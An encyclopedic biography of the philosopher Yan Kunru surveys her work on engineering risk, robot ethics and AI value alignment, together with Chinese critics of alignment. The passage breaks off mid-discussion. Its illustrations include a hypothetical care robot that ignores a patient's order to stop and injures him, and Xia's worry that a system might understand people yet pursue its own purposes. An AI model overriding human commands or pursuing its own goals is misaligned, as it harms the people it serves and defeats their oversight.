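# Yan Kunru: philosopher of science and technology at South China University of Technology

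## Education, posts and research before artificial intelligence, 1996–2017

Yan Kunru (闫坤如, born 1977) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology and a professor in the School of Marxism at South China University of Technology (SCUT) in Guangzhou. Readers are most likely to come across her name in Chinese debates about robot ethics and value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values. She is not the same person as Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who also writes on value alignment.

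### Education and posts

Yan comes from Baoding in Hebei, a province of northern China. The main source for her student years is South China University of Technology's *Yan Kunru* (2016), a one-paragraph profile in English. She studied in the philosophy department of Hebei University from 1996 to 2000. She then spent three years in the philosophy department of Wuhan University, where she specialised in logic, and three more, from 2003 to 2006, on the philosophy of science and technology at Sun Yat-sen University. (The profile has "Zhongshan University", after the Chinese form of Sun Yat-sen's name.)

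SCUT lists no degree for any of these periods, but their lengths of four, three and three years match the usual Chinese sequence of bachelor's, master's and doctorate. The journal that published Yan's *Perception of Engineering Risk and Its Implications to Ethics* (2016) also described her in its author note as 哲学博士 (doctor of philosophy), without naming the university. It was probably Sun Yat-sen, because she studied there last. The bachelor's from Hebei and the master's from Wuhan are inferred from the dates alone. If these inferences are right, she trained in logic during her master's, and her doctorate is in the philosophy of science and technology.

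Her career at SCUT is harder to date because the profile lists no joining date, promotions or offices. She was a professor by January 2016, less than ten years after she left Sun Yat-sen and before she turned forty. At that time she gave her address as SCUT's Research Center for Philosophy of Science and Technology. The author note to her *Robot Ethics* (2019) lists her as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the School of Marxism. She may have changed units, or belonged to both and put a different one on each article.

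Chinese academics list "doctoral supervisor" (博士生导师) beside their rank to show that their university lets them take on doctoral students. Professors do not get this standing automatically. Quanyong Zhu, another teacher at South China University of Technology, was an associate professor and master's supervisor until 2018 and has been a full professor since 2019, but is still listed as a master's supervisor, according to the university's profile *Quanyong Zhu*. Zou Guangwen joined the philosophy department at Tsinghua University in Beijing in September 1999 and became a doctoral supervisor the following March, according to Tsinghua University's *Zou Guangwen*. Yan's 2019 author note lists her as a doctoral supervisor as well as a professor. The 2016 note does not mention doctoral supervision, so she may have gained the standing in the intervening years, though author notes are short and people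 leave things out of them.

### Dialectics of nature and the School of Marxism

SCUT lists "dialectics of nature" first among the courses Yan taught. This is the older Chinese name for her discipline, the philosophy of science and technology. It comes from Friedrich Engels, who used it for manuscripts he wrote between 1873 and 1882. In *中国共产党开创自然辩证法事业的历程和成就*, an article on the Communist Party's part in building the field, Zhang Yunfei (张云飞, 2021) divides the theory into a Marxist view of nature, a view of science and technology, a methodology of science and technology, and an account of how science and technology affect society.

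In practice, the discipline is broader than its old name, dialectics of nature, suggests. The English subtitle of the Journal of Dialectics of Nature (2019) covers the philosophy, history, sociology and cultural study of science and technology. In the May 2019 issue, Chen Jiaming distinguishes knowledge from understanding and argues that understanding a thing requires grasping the evidence or reasons behind it. This thesis would fit in an English-language epistemology journal.

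Methodology came first historically, at least in the philosophy of technology. Liu (2026), in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, begins the history in June 1956, when the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group on dialectics of nature under Yu Guangyuan. The group's journal followed in October, and early in 1957 it published two short papers that Liu treats as the starting point for the philosophy of technology in China. In one, Qian Xuesen, a founder of engineering cybernetics, wrote that the most important thing in the technical sciences is to join theory to practice, and that engineers solve complicated practical problems partly by association and guesswork. He wanted philosophers to study such "unscientific" methods. In the other, the philosopher Chen Changshu complained that his colleagues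 studied the methods of basic science but neglected those of technology, and told them to master at least one technical speciality.

South China University of Technology gives Yan's main field as the methodology of the philosophy of science and technology, the oldest part of the discipline. Logic is a natural preparation for that work, since a methodologist asks which inferences from evidence to theory are sound.

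Liu dates the discipline's start as an institution to a November 1985 conference in Chengdu that planned a professional committee for the philosophy of technology. In 1991 a textbook by Huang Shunji and others divided the field into the ontology, epistemology and value theory of science and technology, a division that teachers still use. The best-known school formed around Chen Changshu at Northeastern University in Shenyang, which opened a doctoral programme in 1993. Yan has no known post there, but the university's social science journal published her 2016 article on risk and her 2019 article on robots.

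Northeastern's series of doctoral books gives a fair idea of how research interests shifted while Yan was a student and then a young teacher. Apart from Chen's collected papers, the first batch, from 2001 to 2003, is mostly about technological innovation. Later batches turn to alienation, the environment and the ethical limits on technology, and Feng Jun's 2013 volume in the series presents a multi-level model for controlling technological risk. Liu links the wider shift to the strains that rapid growth put on society and the environment after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Given that shift, Yan's move from method to risk and ethics looks much less unusual.

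Such a philosopher works in a School of Marxism partly for historical reasons. The scholars who campaigned for the new discipline in the early 1980s wanted it to develop under Marxist guidance, and one of them, Zou Shangang, called in 1983 for a new branch of Marxist philosophy. The other reason is teaching. *学院简介*, an introduction to South China Normal University's School of Marxism, lists the school's main duties as teaching the political-theory courses that all the university's undergraduates and graduates take and developing Marxist theory as a discipline. Dialectics of nature suits that teaching at an engineering university because it is a part of Marxist theory that deals with the subjects the students study.

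Under this arrangement, some scholars work in unexpected departments. Luo Dong of SCUT took a first degree in physics and works on scientific objectivity and on philosophical problems in theories of gravity. South China University of Technology's *Luo Dong* (2026) gives his department as the section that teaches political theory to graduate students. At Northeastern, Wang and Wang, who write on engineering ethics in *The Responsibility Deficiency of "Engineering Bystanders" in Engineering Ecology* (2026), belong to the School of Marxism and list the philosophy of science and technology as their field. One can infer little about a philosopher's arguments from such an affiliation. Liu, who works in a School of Marxism himself, does describe a marked return to Marx's texts in the field since 2015, but the abstract of Yan's 2016 article uses the vocabulary of risk research and engineering ethics.

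Her other courses were logic, analytical philosophy, the sociology of science and technology, and case studies in science policy and technology management. She also taught public relations and the administration of pay and benefits, which were unexpected given her training. She may have taught these to future administrators at the School of Politics and Public Administration, which South China University of Technology lists among the units where Zhu has served since 2009. She had thus taught subjects close to the practical matter of her risk article, in which organisations have to explain themselves to a worried public.

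### Engineering risk and the people who perceive it

The article opened the first 2016 issue of Northeastern's journal. It was part of a project that the city of Guangzhou supported under its Twelfth Five-Year plan for philosophy and social science (grant 15G04). Yan asks why people who face the same engineering risk perceive it differently, and how ethics can help close the gap.

In *Risk Perception*, Webler defines a risk as the chance that a specific threat will cause a specific harm, and a risk perception as a personal opinion about a risk. On this definition, anything people care about can be at risk, including health, property, reputation and values such as justice. So two people can agree on the probability of an accident and still disagree about the risk, because they have different losses in mind.

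Yan starts from the claim that engineering risk is both objectively real and subjectively constructed. A tank of chemicals can leak whatever people believe, but how dangerous it seems depends partly on who is judging. She adds that the parties to a project perceive the same risk differently, and that each party's perception changes.

She sorts the causes into objective and subjective factors. The objective factors include the nature of the risk, how familiar it is, how catastrophic it could be, and whether anyone can predict or control it. The subjective factors are a person's knowledge of the risk, attitude to risk, and cognitive strategies for judging it.

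To see how the factors work together, suppose a city plans a waste incinerator. An engineer who has run such plants for twenty years finds the hazard familiar and thinks of it as something an operator controls. A woman who lives across the road from the site has never been inside an incinerator and could not switch this one off if it went wrong. If both see the same table of expected emissions, they may well form different opinions without either having misread it. If an incinerator in another city then catches fire, her opinion may shift sharply overnight, although nothing about the planned plant has changed.

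The case also exposes a weakness in how Yan sorts the factors. She lists familiarity as objective, but the incinerator is familiar to the engineer and strange to the neighbour. Much the same is true of control. Both seem to be relations between a person and a hazard, so they belong partly to each of her two groups. This matters in practice because the remedy depends on the cause. An engineer can make a plant less catastrophic by redesigning it, but for it to become familiar, the neighbours have to visit it, ask questions and get answers.

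Yan proposes three remedies. The first concerns the responsibility of engineers, a theme she returns to in her later work on robots, for which she had a grant from the National Social Science Fund, China's main state fund for the humanities and social sciences. The second is an ethics of risk communication among the parties. The third is an ethics of decision-making for what Chinese officials call social stability assessment, in which they consider, before approving a major project, whether it is likely to cause public unrest.

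That procedure matters most for what Chinese scholars call 邻避 facilities, from the English "not in my back yard". Tong and Zhang (2016), in *重大邻避设施决策风险评价的关系谱系与价值演进*, count nuclear power stations, waste and sewage plants, motorways, railways and large chemical works among these. They describe four assessments for such projects. The economic assessment is the foundation, the safety assessment is the safeguard, the environmental assessment goes deeper, and the social stability assessment is the goal of the process.

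In that last assessment, officials also have to measure public perception, because people may protest over a fear that has no basis in the emissions data. An official who ignores such a fear has done the assessment badly, but officials can easily be tempted to treat it as a nuisance and manage the people who hold it. Yan treats the assessment as a matter of ethics, which at least raises the question of how officials ought to decide, as well as how they can avoid a protest.

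Tian and Chen (2015), in *邻避风险的运作机制研究*, studied a dispute over a waste-sorting transfer station in a place they call BOBO City. The case supports Yan's premise but raises doubts about how far her remedies would go in a real dispute. Tian and Chen found that the two sides understood the risk through different mental schemes, which was an important reason why communication between them failed. But they also found that the residents, increasingly attached to their homes, turned to irregular action because they had no institutional channel for pressing their interests. Local leaders stood to gain economic and political resources from the project, while the protests eroded their authority. The result was a cycle in which officials approve a project, residents protest and the project stops.

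Better communication would have addressed the mismatch in that dispute, but not the missing channel or the leaders' incentives. An ethics of decision could address those, provided it covers who has a say and who profits as well as how officials weigh the danger. A single case cannot show how common the pattern is, but it is a reason to doubt that perception is the main thing to fix.

Yan wants to eliminate or reduce the differences in perception so that people can assess risks reasonably and avoid or control them. If risk is partly a construction, though, it is also unclear whose perception the others should move towards. Moving everyone towards the engineers' view would mean dropping the subjective half of her opening claim whenever it becomes inconvenient, while moving them towards the neighbours' view would discard the engineers' measurements.

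Her proposal would be most defensible if it separated differences in information from differences in stake. If the neighbour believes the incinerator will emit ten times as much as it will, correcting the figure helps both her and the engineer. But if she objects because she will live beside it and he will not, there is no error to correct. Tong and Zhang argue that the values behind such decisions have shifted from economic development, through trust in science and concern for ecology, to environmental justice, which includes who bears the harm. By the standard of environmental justice, a persistent gap between the engineer's perception and the neighbour's may be evidence that the plan is unfair to her, and an official who talked her out of her view would lose that evidence.

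## The turn to AI ethics and machine responsibility, 2018–2023

In her 2019 article *Robot Ethics*, Yan acknowledges one grant, project 18BZX047 of the National Social Science Fund. She gives only the number, and the project's title and outcome remain unconfirmed. It was very probably a general project in philosophy, awarded in 2018 with a budget of about 200,000 yuan. Nankai University's social science research bulletin, *社科简讯* (2018), lists law projects with numbers beginning 18BFX as general projects, the fund's most common type, at 200,000 yuan each. FX stands for *faxue* (law), so ZX presumably stands for *zhexue* (philosophy).

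A grant of that size does not pay for much, but few applicants get one. Nankai puts the national success rate that year at 15.2 per cent. The National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science published the awards on 21 June 2018, and universities quickly compared their results. Yan's old university, Sun Yat-sen, won 57 awards from 237 applications, its highest total to date and the third-highest in the country, according to its *57 SYSU projects receive funding from NSSFC in 2018* (2018).

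Her award came early in a boom in AI research in the Chinese humanities and social sciences. Wuhan University Library (2021), in *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析*, counted 232 AI-related projects of the fund between 2017 and 2021. The number grew steadily, then surged in 2020. Chinese articles on AI in these fields also multiplied after July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for developing a new generation of AI. The plan includes ethical norms among the safeguards for developing the technology. It uses the word "ethics" about fifteen times, according to Hou (侯, 2022) in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a survey of Chinese AI ethics. Yan already worked on technological risk, so this interest in AI ethics gave her an obvious opening.

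### From engineering risk to the risks of AI

Yan had begun writing about AI before the grant arrived. On 10 January 2018 she and Ma Shaoqing, also of SCUT's School of Marxism, submitted an article on AI to the Northeastern University journal that had published her work on engineering risk. It appeared that July. They credit two other sources of funding, a basic research fund at SCUT and a major project of the National Social Science Fund (17ZDA028). Major projects are much bigger than general ones, and those at Nankai in 2018 received 800,000 yuan each. Yan and Ma do not say who led the major project, so the credit is not evidence that Yan did.

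In *Ethical Problem of Artificial Intelligence and Its Protocol Path*, Yan and Ma (2018) write that AI promotes social development and has changed how people produce things and how they think. But they also consider it a disruptive technology and expect risks from it, such as a wider gap between rich and poor and damage to the environment. They expect two ethical problems as well: conflicts over responsibility and the "social enlargement of risk" (风险的社会扩大).

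The Chinese phrase is close to "the social amplification of risk", a standard idea in risk research that news coverage and public reaction can make the consequences of an accident far larger than the physical damage. If Yan and Ma mean this, they have applied the central concern of Yan's 2016 article, how people perceive a hazard, to AI. They may only mean that the risks spread through society. Either way, Yan still uses the vocabulary of risk, and "risk" is one of the paper's four keywords.

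The remedies changed more. Yan and Ma propose rules for the people who design and use intelligent machines, professional ethics for those who work in AI, and better laws. They no longer include the ethics of risk communication that Yan had wanted in 2016. This is a loss, because AI systems too affect people who neither design nor use them. If a screening program rejects a woman's job application, rules for designers and users give her no say in whether an employer should rely on the program.

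Another of their keywords is the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a 2017 conference of AI researchers in California. Hou writes that the China Electronics Standardization Institute drew on these principles for a 2019 report on the ethical risks of AI, and proposed that AI should serve fundamental human interests and that developers should make clear who is responsible for a design. A year earlier, Yan and Ma had named protecting humanity's fundamental interests as a purpose of regulation. The overlap probably comes from shared sources and a shared official vocabulary, since nothing suggests that the institute had read their work.

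Some people in the Chinese debate, such as Chen Xiaoping, who chairs the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, put less weight on regulation. In 2019 Chen accepted that AI was causing ethical problems for which nobody yet had adequate norms. But he thought that new industries always have such problems, that only further development of the technology and the industry removes them, and that slowing the industry merely delays the solution. Yan and Ma, by contrast, hold that only regulation can effectively secure the safe use of intelligent machines.

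### Whose ethics is robot ethics?

In the 2019 article, Yan takes up the conflict over responsibility, beginning with a dispute among scholars about whether robot ethics is an ethics of machines or of human beings. Medical ethics is mainly about what doctors should do, while animal ethics is about how people should treat animals, and "robot ethics" could follow either pattern.

Yan starts from a distinction that foreign scholars draw between two connected fields. Machine ethics is about how machines can behave ethically towards people, and robot ethics is about how people should design, handle and treat robots. She argues that the machine bears responsibility in machine ethics, while people bear it in robot ethics. She therefore answers the question in her title by concluding that robot ethics is an ethics of human beings.

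Okamoto Shinpei (岡本慎平, 2013), in *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学*, described robot ethics as one field splitting in two directions. Some philosophers studied the social impact of robots such as autonomous weapons and sex robots, and others asked how an artefact could become a moral agent. Yan uses the name only for work on human conduct. The difference is partly one of labels, but hers have a practical advantage because a researcher in robot ethics can ask what a manufacturer owes the public without first settling whether a robot could ever be a moral agent.

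Finally, she argues that robots will develop in an ethical way only if people analyse their ethical stance towards robots, examine the research approaches of robot ethics, and provide institutional guarantees.

An example, not Yan's own, shows what these requirements might involve. Suppose a hospital buys a robot that lifts patients from bed to wheelchair. Halfway through a lift, an old man recovering from a hip operation shouts at it to stop. The robot carries on, because its software rates a half-finished lift as more dangerous than a finished one. The man twists, falls and breaks his wrist.

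Suppose a hospital robot is lifting a patient who tells it to stop, but it continues and he is hurt. Machine ethics concerns what the robot should have done. Stopping in mid-air might also have hurt him, so someone has to work out how such a robot should weigh a patient's refusal against the danger of obeying it. Yan's robot ethics concerns the people involved, including whether the manufacturer tested the lift on anyone frail, whether the hospital knew that the robot could override a patient, and why the nurse was at the other end of the ward.

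The answer to the question about the nurse may lie in her stance towards the robot. She would have felt free to leave if she had come to see it as a colleague who knew the job, but would probably have stayed beside it with a hand on the switch if she had seen it as a hoist. Research approaches affect the repair, because engineers could write a fixed rule about refusals or train the software on examples of good lifts, and their choice affects whether anyone can later explain a failure. Institutional guarantees might include a record of every lift, an investigator with the right to read it, and a rule that settles in advance who compensates the patient. Without such a rule, the hospital and the manufacturer will blame each other. Hou summarises a 2017 proposal by Duan Weiwen that is useful here, which is to separate responsibility for controlling an artificial agent from responsibility for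 designing it. The hospital would then answer for leaving the robot unattended, and the manufacturer for the software that ignored the shout.

### Ethical behaviour without a responsible machine

The case also exposes a difficulty in Yan's division. She treats the party whose behaviour is under study as the party responsible for it, but the two can be different. If the manufacturer rewrote the software so that the robot treated refusals properly, that would be machine ethics by her definition, because it concerns how a machine behaves towards people. Yet if the new software failed, people would hold the manufacturer responsible, not the robot.

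Much simpler machines work in the same way. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand does what a considerate person would do, but if the sensor fails and the door crushes someone's fingers, the building's owner is responsible.

Yan defines machine ethics by behaviour that *accords with* ethics (符合伦理道德), and a thing can accord with a standard without understanding it. Kant distinguished an action that merely conforms to duty from one done out of duty. Only the second requires an agent who grasps the reason. If machine ethics requires only conformity, it does not follow that the machine bears responsibility. It would follow if "ethical behaviour" meant acting for one's own moral reasons, but that is a far more demanding standard, and machine ethics would then have no uncontroversial examples to study.

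Yan may have meant something weaker when she called the machine the bearer of responsibility in machine ethics. The Chinese word 责任 can mean either duty or blame, so she could mean only that the machine has a duty to behave as required. The distinction holds on this reading, but it no longer settles who is liable for the man's broken wrist.

A well-known proposal for robot rules shows how much responsibility stays with people in machine ethics. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu, whose "Confucian Robotic Ethics" appeared in Chinese in 2018, derives three principles from the *Analects*. A robot must first fulfil its assigned role. Where it has other options, it must not do what people would find most objectionable. It must also help people who seek to improve morally, provided that this breaks neither of the other principles, and refuse to help with wicked plans. Hou reports Fang Xudong's objection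 that putting the role first could make a robot morally indifferent. The lifting robot might see a second patient collapse and continue with its own task because rescue is not part of its role. In that case, the fault would lie with whoever ranked the principles in that order. A company that gives its robots an ethical code therefore becomes responsible for the code as well.

Another of Liu's critics, Wu Tongli, argued in 2020 that people who design AI this way, hoping to govern it by a complete set of rules, assume that human beings can bear responsibility as moral agents and that AI cannot. So people were already doing machine ethics with human beings as the responsible party, a combination that Yan's division doesn't allow for. The boundary between machine ethics and robot ethics is still unsettled. Wang and Chen's *From “Accord with Ethical Design” to “Start from Ethical Design”* (2025)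 calls the ethical design of AI a core topic of machine ethics, whereas Yan's definitions put the question of how people should design robots under robot ethics.

Keeping responsibility with people can even change what a robot ought to do. In *反思機器人的道德擬人主義*, Ho Tsung-Hsing (何宗興, 2020) argues against the view that moral rules for human beings apply equally to any robot that behaves as well as a human being. He tests this view on paternalism, which means overriding someone's wishes for that person's own good. Drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes between people, Ho argues that robots should face stricter limits on paternalism than people do because they lack personhood and cannot take part in personal relationships. A nurse who knows the old man might sometimes be right to finish lifting him despite his protests, but on Ho's view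 the robot would have less licence to do so. An engineer therefore cannot simply copy a good nurse's conduct into the machine, and each of Yan's two fields depends on results from the other.

### Could a machine be a moral agent?

Yan lists 道德主体 among her keywords and translates it as "moral agent". The Chinese term literally means "moral subject", which suggests an inner life more strongly than "moral agent" does. Some Chinese authors prefer 道德行为者, "one who acts morally", and the same claim about a machine can sound bold or modest depending on which term is used.

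Several of them allow machines some form of agency. In 2018, Zhang Zhengqing and Huang Xiaowei proposed that an intelligent machine could bear moral responsibility as an "Other", which they presented as one way for AI to become a moral agent. Wu went further, arguing that an AI that can judge a situation independently and adjust the rules it applies is truly autonomous and should count as a moral agent. By that standard, the lifting robot might qualify if it learned to treat a frightened patient differently from a confused one. But it is unclear what holding the robot responsible would mean. A court can fine a company because the company has money and people who act for it. The robot has neither, and switching it off would be a repair or a precaution rather than a punishment.

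Those who deny that machines have moral agency mostly appeal to what machines lack. In 2021 Liu Yong'an pointed to consciousness, first-person self-reflection, and empathy. Dai Yibin thought that robots cannot be moral agents because they have no mental states, but he left open whether people might have duties towards them, for instance towards a care robot that can talk and attends to an old person face to face. Yang Tongjin (杨通进, 2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展*, finds that robot ethicists have come to count robots both as moral agents and as beings owed moral treatment. Yan's definition of robot ethics includes "treating" robots, so it allows for the possibility Dai left open, that people have duties towards robots that have no duties themselves.

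In *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree. Narrow AI follows rules written by people, who bear all the responsibility. More general systems become "collaborative moral subjects" that share it. Luo and Li see signs of this in GPT-4 and in Paro, a companion robot to which users form real emotional attachments. A superintelligent system would be a quasi-subject and might go beyond human ethical frameworks.

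Their argument draws on the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea that technology mediates moral life by changing what people notice and which actions come easily to them. It does not depend on any likeness between machines and people. Driver assistance is one of their examples. The law requires drivers to supervise the car throughout, but their alertness falls with long use, and a name like Autopilot encourages them to trust the system too much. After a crash, the manufacturer can point out that it never claimed the system would replace the driver.

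This is a real problem for an ethics that assigns responsibility to people one by one. If months of faultless lifts had taught the nurse that she need not watch, her lapse was partly a product of the robot's reliability, and blaming her alone would be unfair. But contributing to an accident is different from answering for it. An icy road contributes to crashes too. When Luo and Li turn to practice, they give the work to designers, users, companies, governments and the public, and they want systems that people can inspect, correct and override. Yan could accept nearly all of that programme without granting the machine any share of the responsibility. Luo and Li do not cite her. (The Yan in their references is Yan Hongxiu, a translator of one of Verbeek's books.)

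*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* (2026), from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, makes a Marxist case against machine agency. It argues that people became moral agents through work. By transforming the world through material production, they also formed themselves and acquired the capacity to set purposes, choose between values and bear social responsibility. On this account, AI is a product of that activity, a tool that stores human knowledge. Algorithms and data determine its behaviour, and it stands outside the social relations in which moral feeling and responsibility developed. A defender of machine agency could reply that this explains how humans became moral agents but doesn't prove that there is no other way to become one.

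The article's political argument is harder to answer. It argues that calling a machine responsible hides the people who hold power over it, and that people who hand their moral judgement to machines will gradually lose the ability to exercise it. The first danger would arise even if some future machine did deserve to be called a moral agent. For example, a hospital that could blame its robot would have less reason to employ enough nurses. This argument supports Yan's insistence on human responsibility better than her definitions do, because it gives a reason for assigning responsibility to humans.

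The article describes the result of such a transfer as a new kind of alienation, Marx's term for when people's own products come to confront and dominate them. Yan had taken up the same theme six years earlier in *The Alienation of Subjectivity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Its Solution* (Yan and Cao, 2020), which turns from responsibility for robots to the standing of human beings as subjects who act and decide. The paper appeared in SCUT's social science journal and is her latest confirmed article on AI before 2024.

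## Work on value alignment since 2024

Yan's next confirmed articles on AI, both about value alignment, came out in 2024, four years after the paper on alienation. She appears to have left SCUT by then. One of the articles, *Exploration of Distributed Pathways for AI Value Alignment*, gives her address as the School of Philosophy and Social Development at South China Normal University, also in Guangzhou. The postcode, 510631, is South China Normal's too, so the address is unlikely to be a mistake. She was still signing as a SCUT professor in 2019, so any move happened between then and 2024. Her SCUT profile is too old to show whether she kept a post there.

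### What alignment involves

An aligned AI system has to respect even the human values that nobody thought to write into its instructions. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difficulty with Goethe's ballad about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants brooms to fetch water and floods the house because he has forgotten the spell that stops them. According to Xia, a system can fail either because it is not intelligent enough to understand what people mean or because it understands but pursues its own purposes.

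According to Xia, engineers have two main ways of giving a machine values. They can represent the values inside it, either as rules in formal logic or by training it on examples that people have labelled with moral judgements. They can also shape its behaviour through feedback, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they rate highly.

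Neither method settles what a value is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often work on alignment without specifying what they mean by human values. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), Julia Li writes that they also tend to treat people's preferences as concrete expressions of their values. A man who watches short videos until two in the morning has shown a preference, but he may not value the habit.

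### Yan's two articles

Studies in Ethics published the first article, the seven-page 人工智能价值对齐的价值表征及伦理路径 ("The Value Representation and Ethical Path of Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment"), on 10 July 2024. "Value representation" could mean the way engineers encode a value in a machine, as in Xia's account, or something observable, such as a preference, that stands in for the value. The title fits both meanings, though Yan's training in logic makes the first a natural guess. The title also doesn't indicate what she asks of designers, users or institutions.

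The argument of the other article, 人工智能体价值对齐的分布式路径探赜, is better documented. Yan begins by arguing that people need alignment because their own rationality is limited and because AI agents are autonomous, uncertain and risky. (The English abstract omits human rationality from these reasons, though it is among the keywords.) "Limited rationality" is close to what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, which means that people have too little time, information and mental capacity to find the best option. Someone who writes an agent's instructions cannot foresee every situation it will meet, and an autonomous agent may meet some of them unsupervised.

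She then examines the moral attributes of AI agents and their 调节作用, which the English abstract translates as "regulatory role". Chinese writers also use 调节 for Verbeek's idea that technology mediates moral life, and she may well have this in mind. She goes on to consider whether alignment is necessary and whether it is possible.

Yan argues that people must properly handle three relations to achieve value alignment: between ethical consensus and plural values, between abstract value rules and the particular settings in which the technology works, and between humanity's ultimate ethical goals and its short-term pursuits.

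Suppose an AI agent manages an old woman's medicines. Everyone agrees that it should respect her, but her daughter thinks this means telling the family about missed tablets, while the woman thinks it means keeping quiet about them. A rule protecting her privacy does not settle whether a missed heart tablet is private. She most wants to keep living in her own flat, but this morning she just wants the reminders to stop.

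Yan's remedy is to set basic moral principles and ethical bottom lines for the development of AI agents, with clear design boundaries, so that agents do not interfere with or harm human values and rights. Most of this work falls on designers. In the abstract she gives users no role, although in 2018 she and Ma had wanted rules for users as well. She only implies a role for institutions. The Chinese sentence about setting the principles has no grammatical subject, so it is unclear whether a ministry, a professional body or the company itself would set them.

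Bottom lines could forbid the agent to lie to the old woman about what she is swallowing, but they could not settle the conflict between her and her daughter, because each wants something that a decent person might want. Most of the conflicts in Yan's three relations are probably of this kind. Limited rationality is also a problem, because the people who draw the bottom lines are no more far-sighted than anyone else. Yan could fairly reply that ruling out a few terrible outcomes takes much less foresight than writing a complete code of conduct.

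It is less clear what makes the route "distributed" (分布式). The word is in the title but not in the abstract, so one cannot simply take the three relations as its definition. Cheng, Hu and Chen used the word in a definite sense that same year in *Distributed Moral Mechanism* (2024). They object to design strategies that expect an AI agent to carry out an external moral norm by itself. They would place the agent in a system with other agents and people, where norms develop through interaction and the participants share moral responsibility. Yan's conclusion seems to conflict with theirs, because she wants basic principles in place to guide development. It would be a mistake to assume that she uses the word in their sense.

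She credits a major project of the National Social Science Fund, 21&ZD063. Zhang and Zhou (2025) credit the same project and give its title as 负责任的人工智能及其实践的哲学研究 (a philosophical study of responsible AI and its practice). Her credit does not show that she led the project, and the same is true of the major project she credited in 2018.

Zhang and Zhou's own research is relevant to her first relation. They measured how sensitive the public is to different values in AI, and found significant differences by age and education but not by gender or profession. Members of a design team are likely to be fairly young and to hold degrees, so a team that looks for an ethical consensus among its own members could get a misleading answer.

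### Early citations

Yuan Xuliang cited both articles within months of their publication, in "The Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment and Their Mitigation Paths", which Studies in Ethics published on 10 November 2024. The article on value representation is fourth in Yuan's references, after works by Norbert Wiener and Stuart Russell and the GPT-4 technical report, and the article on distributed pathways is the twenty-seventh and last. If the references are numbered in order of citation, as they usually are in Chinese journals, Yuan probably cited the first article to introduce the problem and the second near the end of the argument. The references do not show what Yuan took from either article or whether Yuan agreed with Yan.

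This is modest evidence of influence, because authors often cite recent work from the journal they are writing for. Alignment was also a popular subject at Studies in Ethics, which ran an article on it by Li Siwen in the issue between Yan's and Yuan's. Yuan's citation of the Shanghai article is slightly stronger evidence, because Yuan had to look outside the journal for it.

### Value symbiosis

The best-developed Chinese criticisms of alignment do not discuss Yan's work. Xia submitted his article in March 2024, before either of hers appeared, and does not cite her, but his objections also apply to her position.

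Xia argues that alignment tries to fit a single machine ethics to a single human ethics, and that no such human ethics exists. Moral doctrines conflict even within one people at one time, and values change. Forcing machines to match one ethics may entrench whichever values are already dominant and give more power to those who operate the machines. This objection applies less to Yan than to most, since she treats plural values as part of the problem from the start. But she wants basic principles for all development, so the disagreement is over how much those principles contain. Most moral traditions would support a ban on deceiving patients, but not a rule on how much a daughter may know about her mother.

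His technical objection, which follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that much of the common sense people need to behave well is skill that nobody has written down. Xia's examples are how far to stand from a stranger in a lift and how a carer moves a patient, adjusting each gesture to small signs of discomfort. The first example is less convincing now, because current language models can give sensible advice about standing in lifts. The text they learned from has many examples of people following or breaking such conventions. The second is more convincing, because a robot that lifts patients has to slow down when it feels a patient stiffen, and it could not learn to do that from reading.

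Even a machine with plenty of common sense has to work out which parts of it are relevant in a given situation. Xia takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot must fetch a battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same trolley, and the first robot pulls out both. A second robot can deduce the consequences of its actions, but is still working through trivial ones, such as the effect on the colour of the room, when the bomb explodes. A third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is sorting them. This is a serious problem for Yan's second relation, between abstract rules and particular settings. To apply "respect her privacy" to the missed tablet, the agent must notice that the tablet is for her heart, that she also missed one yesterday, and that her daughter is a nurse, while ignoring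 many other facts about the flat.

Xia's solution is to give machines bodies that they must work to maintain. A living thing can die, so some things are good or bad for it, and on this view all value begins there. A machine that was vulnerable in the same way would have a stake in the world and could tell what was relevant. But it would also form its own values, which might be hostile to people. He therefore proposes "value symbiosis" (价值共生) between people and such machines, based on two principles: each side should benefit from the other's existence, and each should recognise the other as having worth in itself.

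He suggests keeping people and machines in different niches for mutual benefit. Machines might be made to prefer deserts, or take on bricklaying and sweeping while people write poems and do philosophy, though so far AI is much better at writing than at laying bricks. He also wants people and machines to depend on each other for skills they lack, so designers must not let a superintelligence control the production of every resource or become more general in its abilities than people.

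That last requirement is a limit that people set in advance and build into the machine, very close to Yan's "design boundaries". Mutual recognition also depends on what people build in, because Xia wants designers to give machines a capacity for empathy. Symbiosis thus seems to need some alignment before it can start. Xia partly accepts this. He calls alignment neither possible nor desirable, but he declines to choose between the two approaches because he thinks alignment belongs to today's limited AI and symbiosis to a future superintelligence. If he is right, symbiosis cannot replace Yan's bottom lines in the systems people use now.

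### Reason alignment and a reply

In *“Value Alignment” or “Reason Alignment”?* (2025), Li Yaming objects to the word "value" itself. Li argues that value alignment assumes a disputed position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and rest on. According to this position, what is right depends on what is valuable, so a machine with the right values will do the right thing. Li thinks this view cannot give an analysable account of value, has trouble making room for duties, and cannot justify the value of actions themselves.

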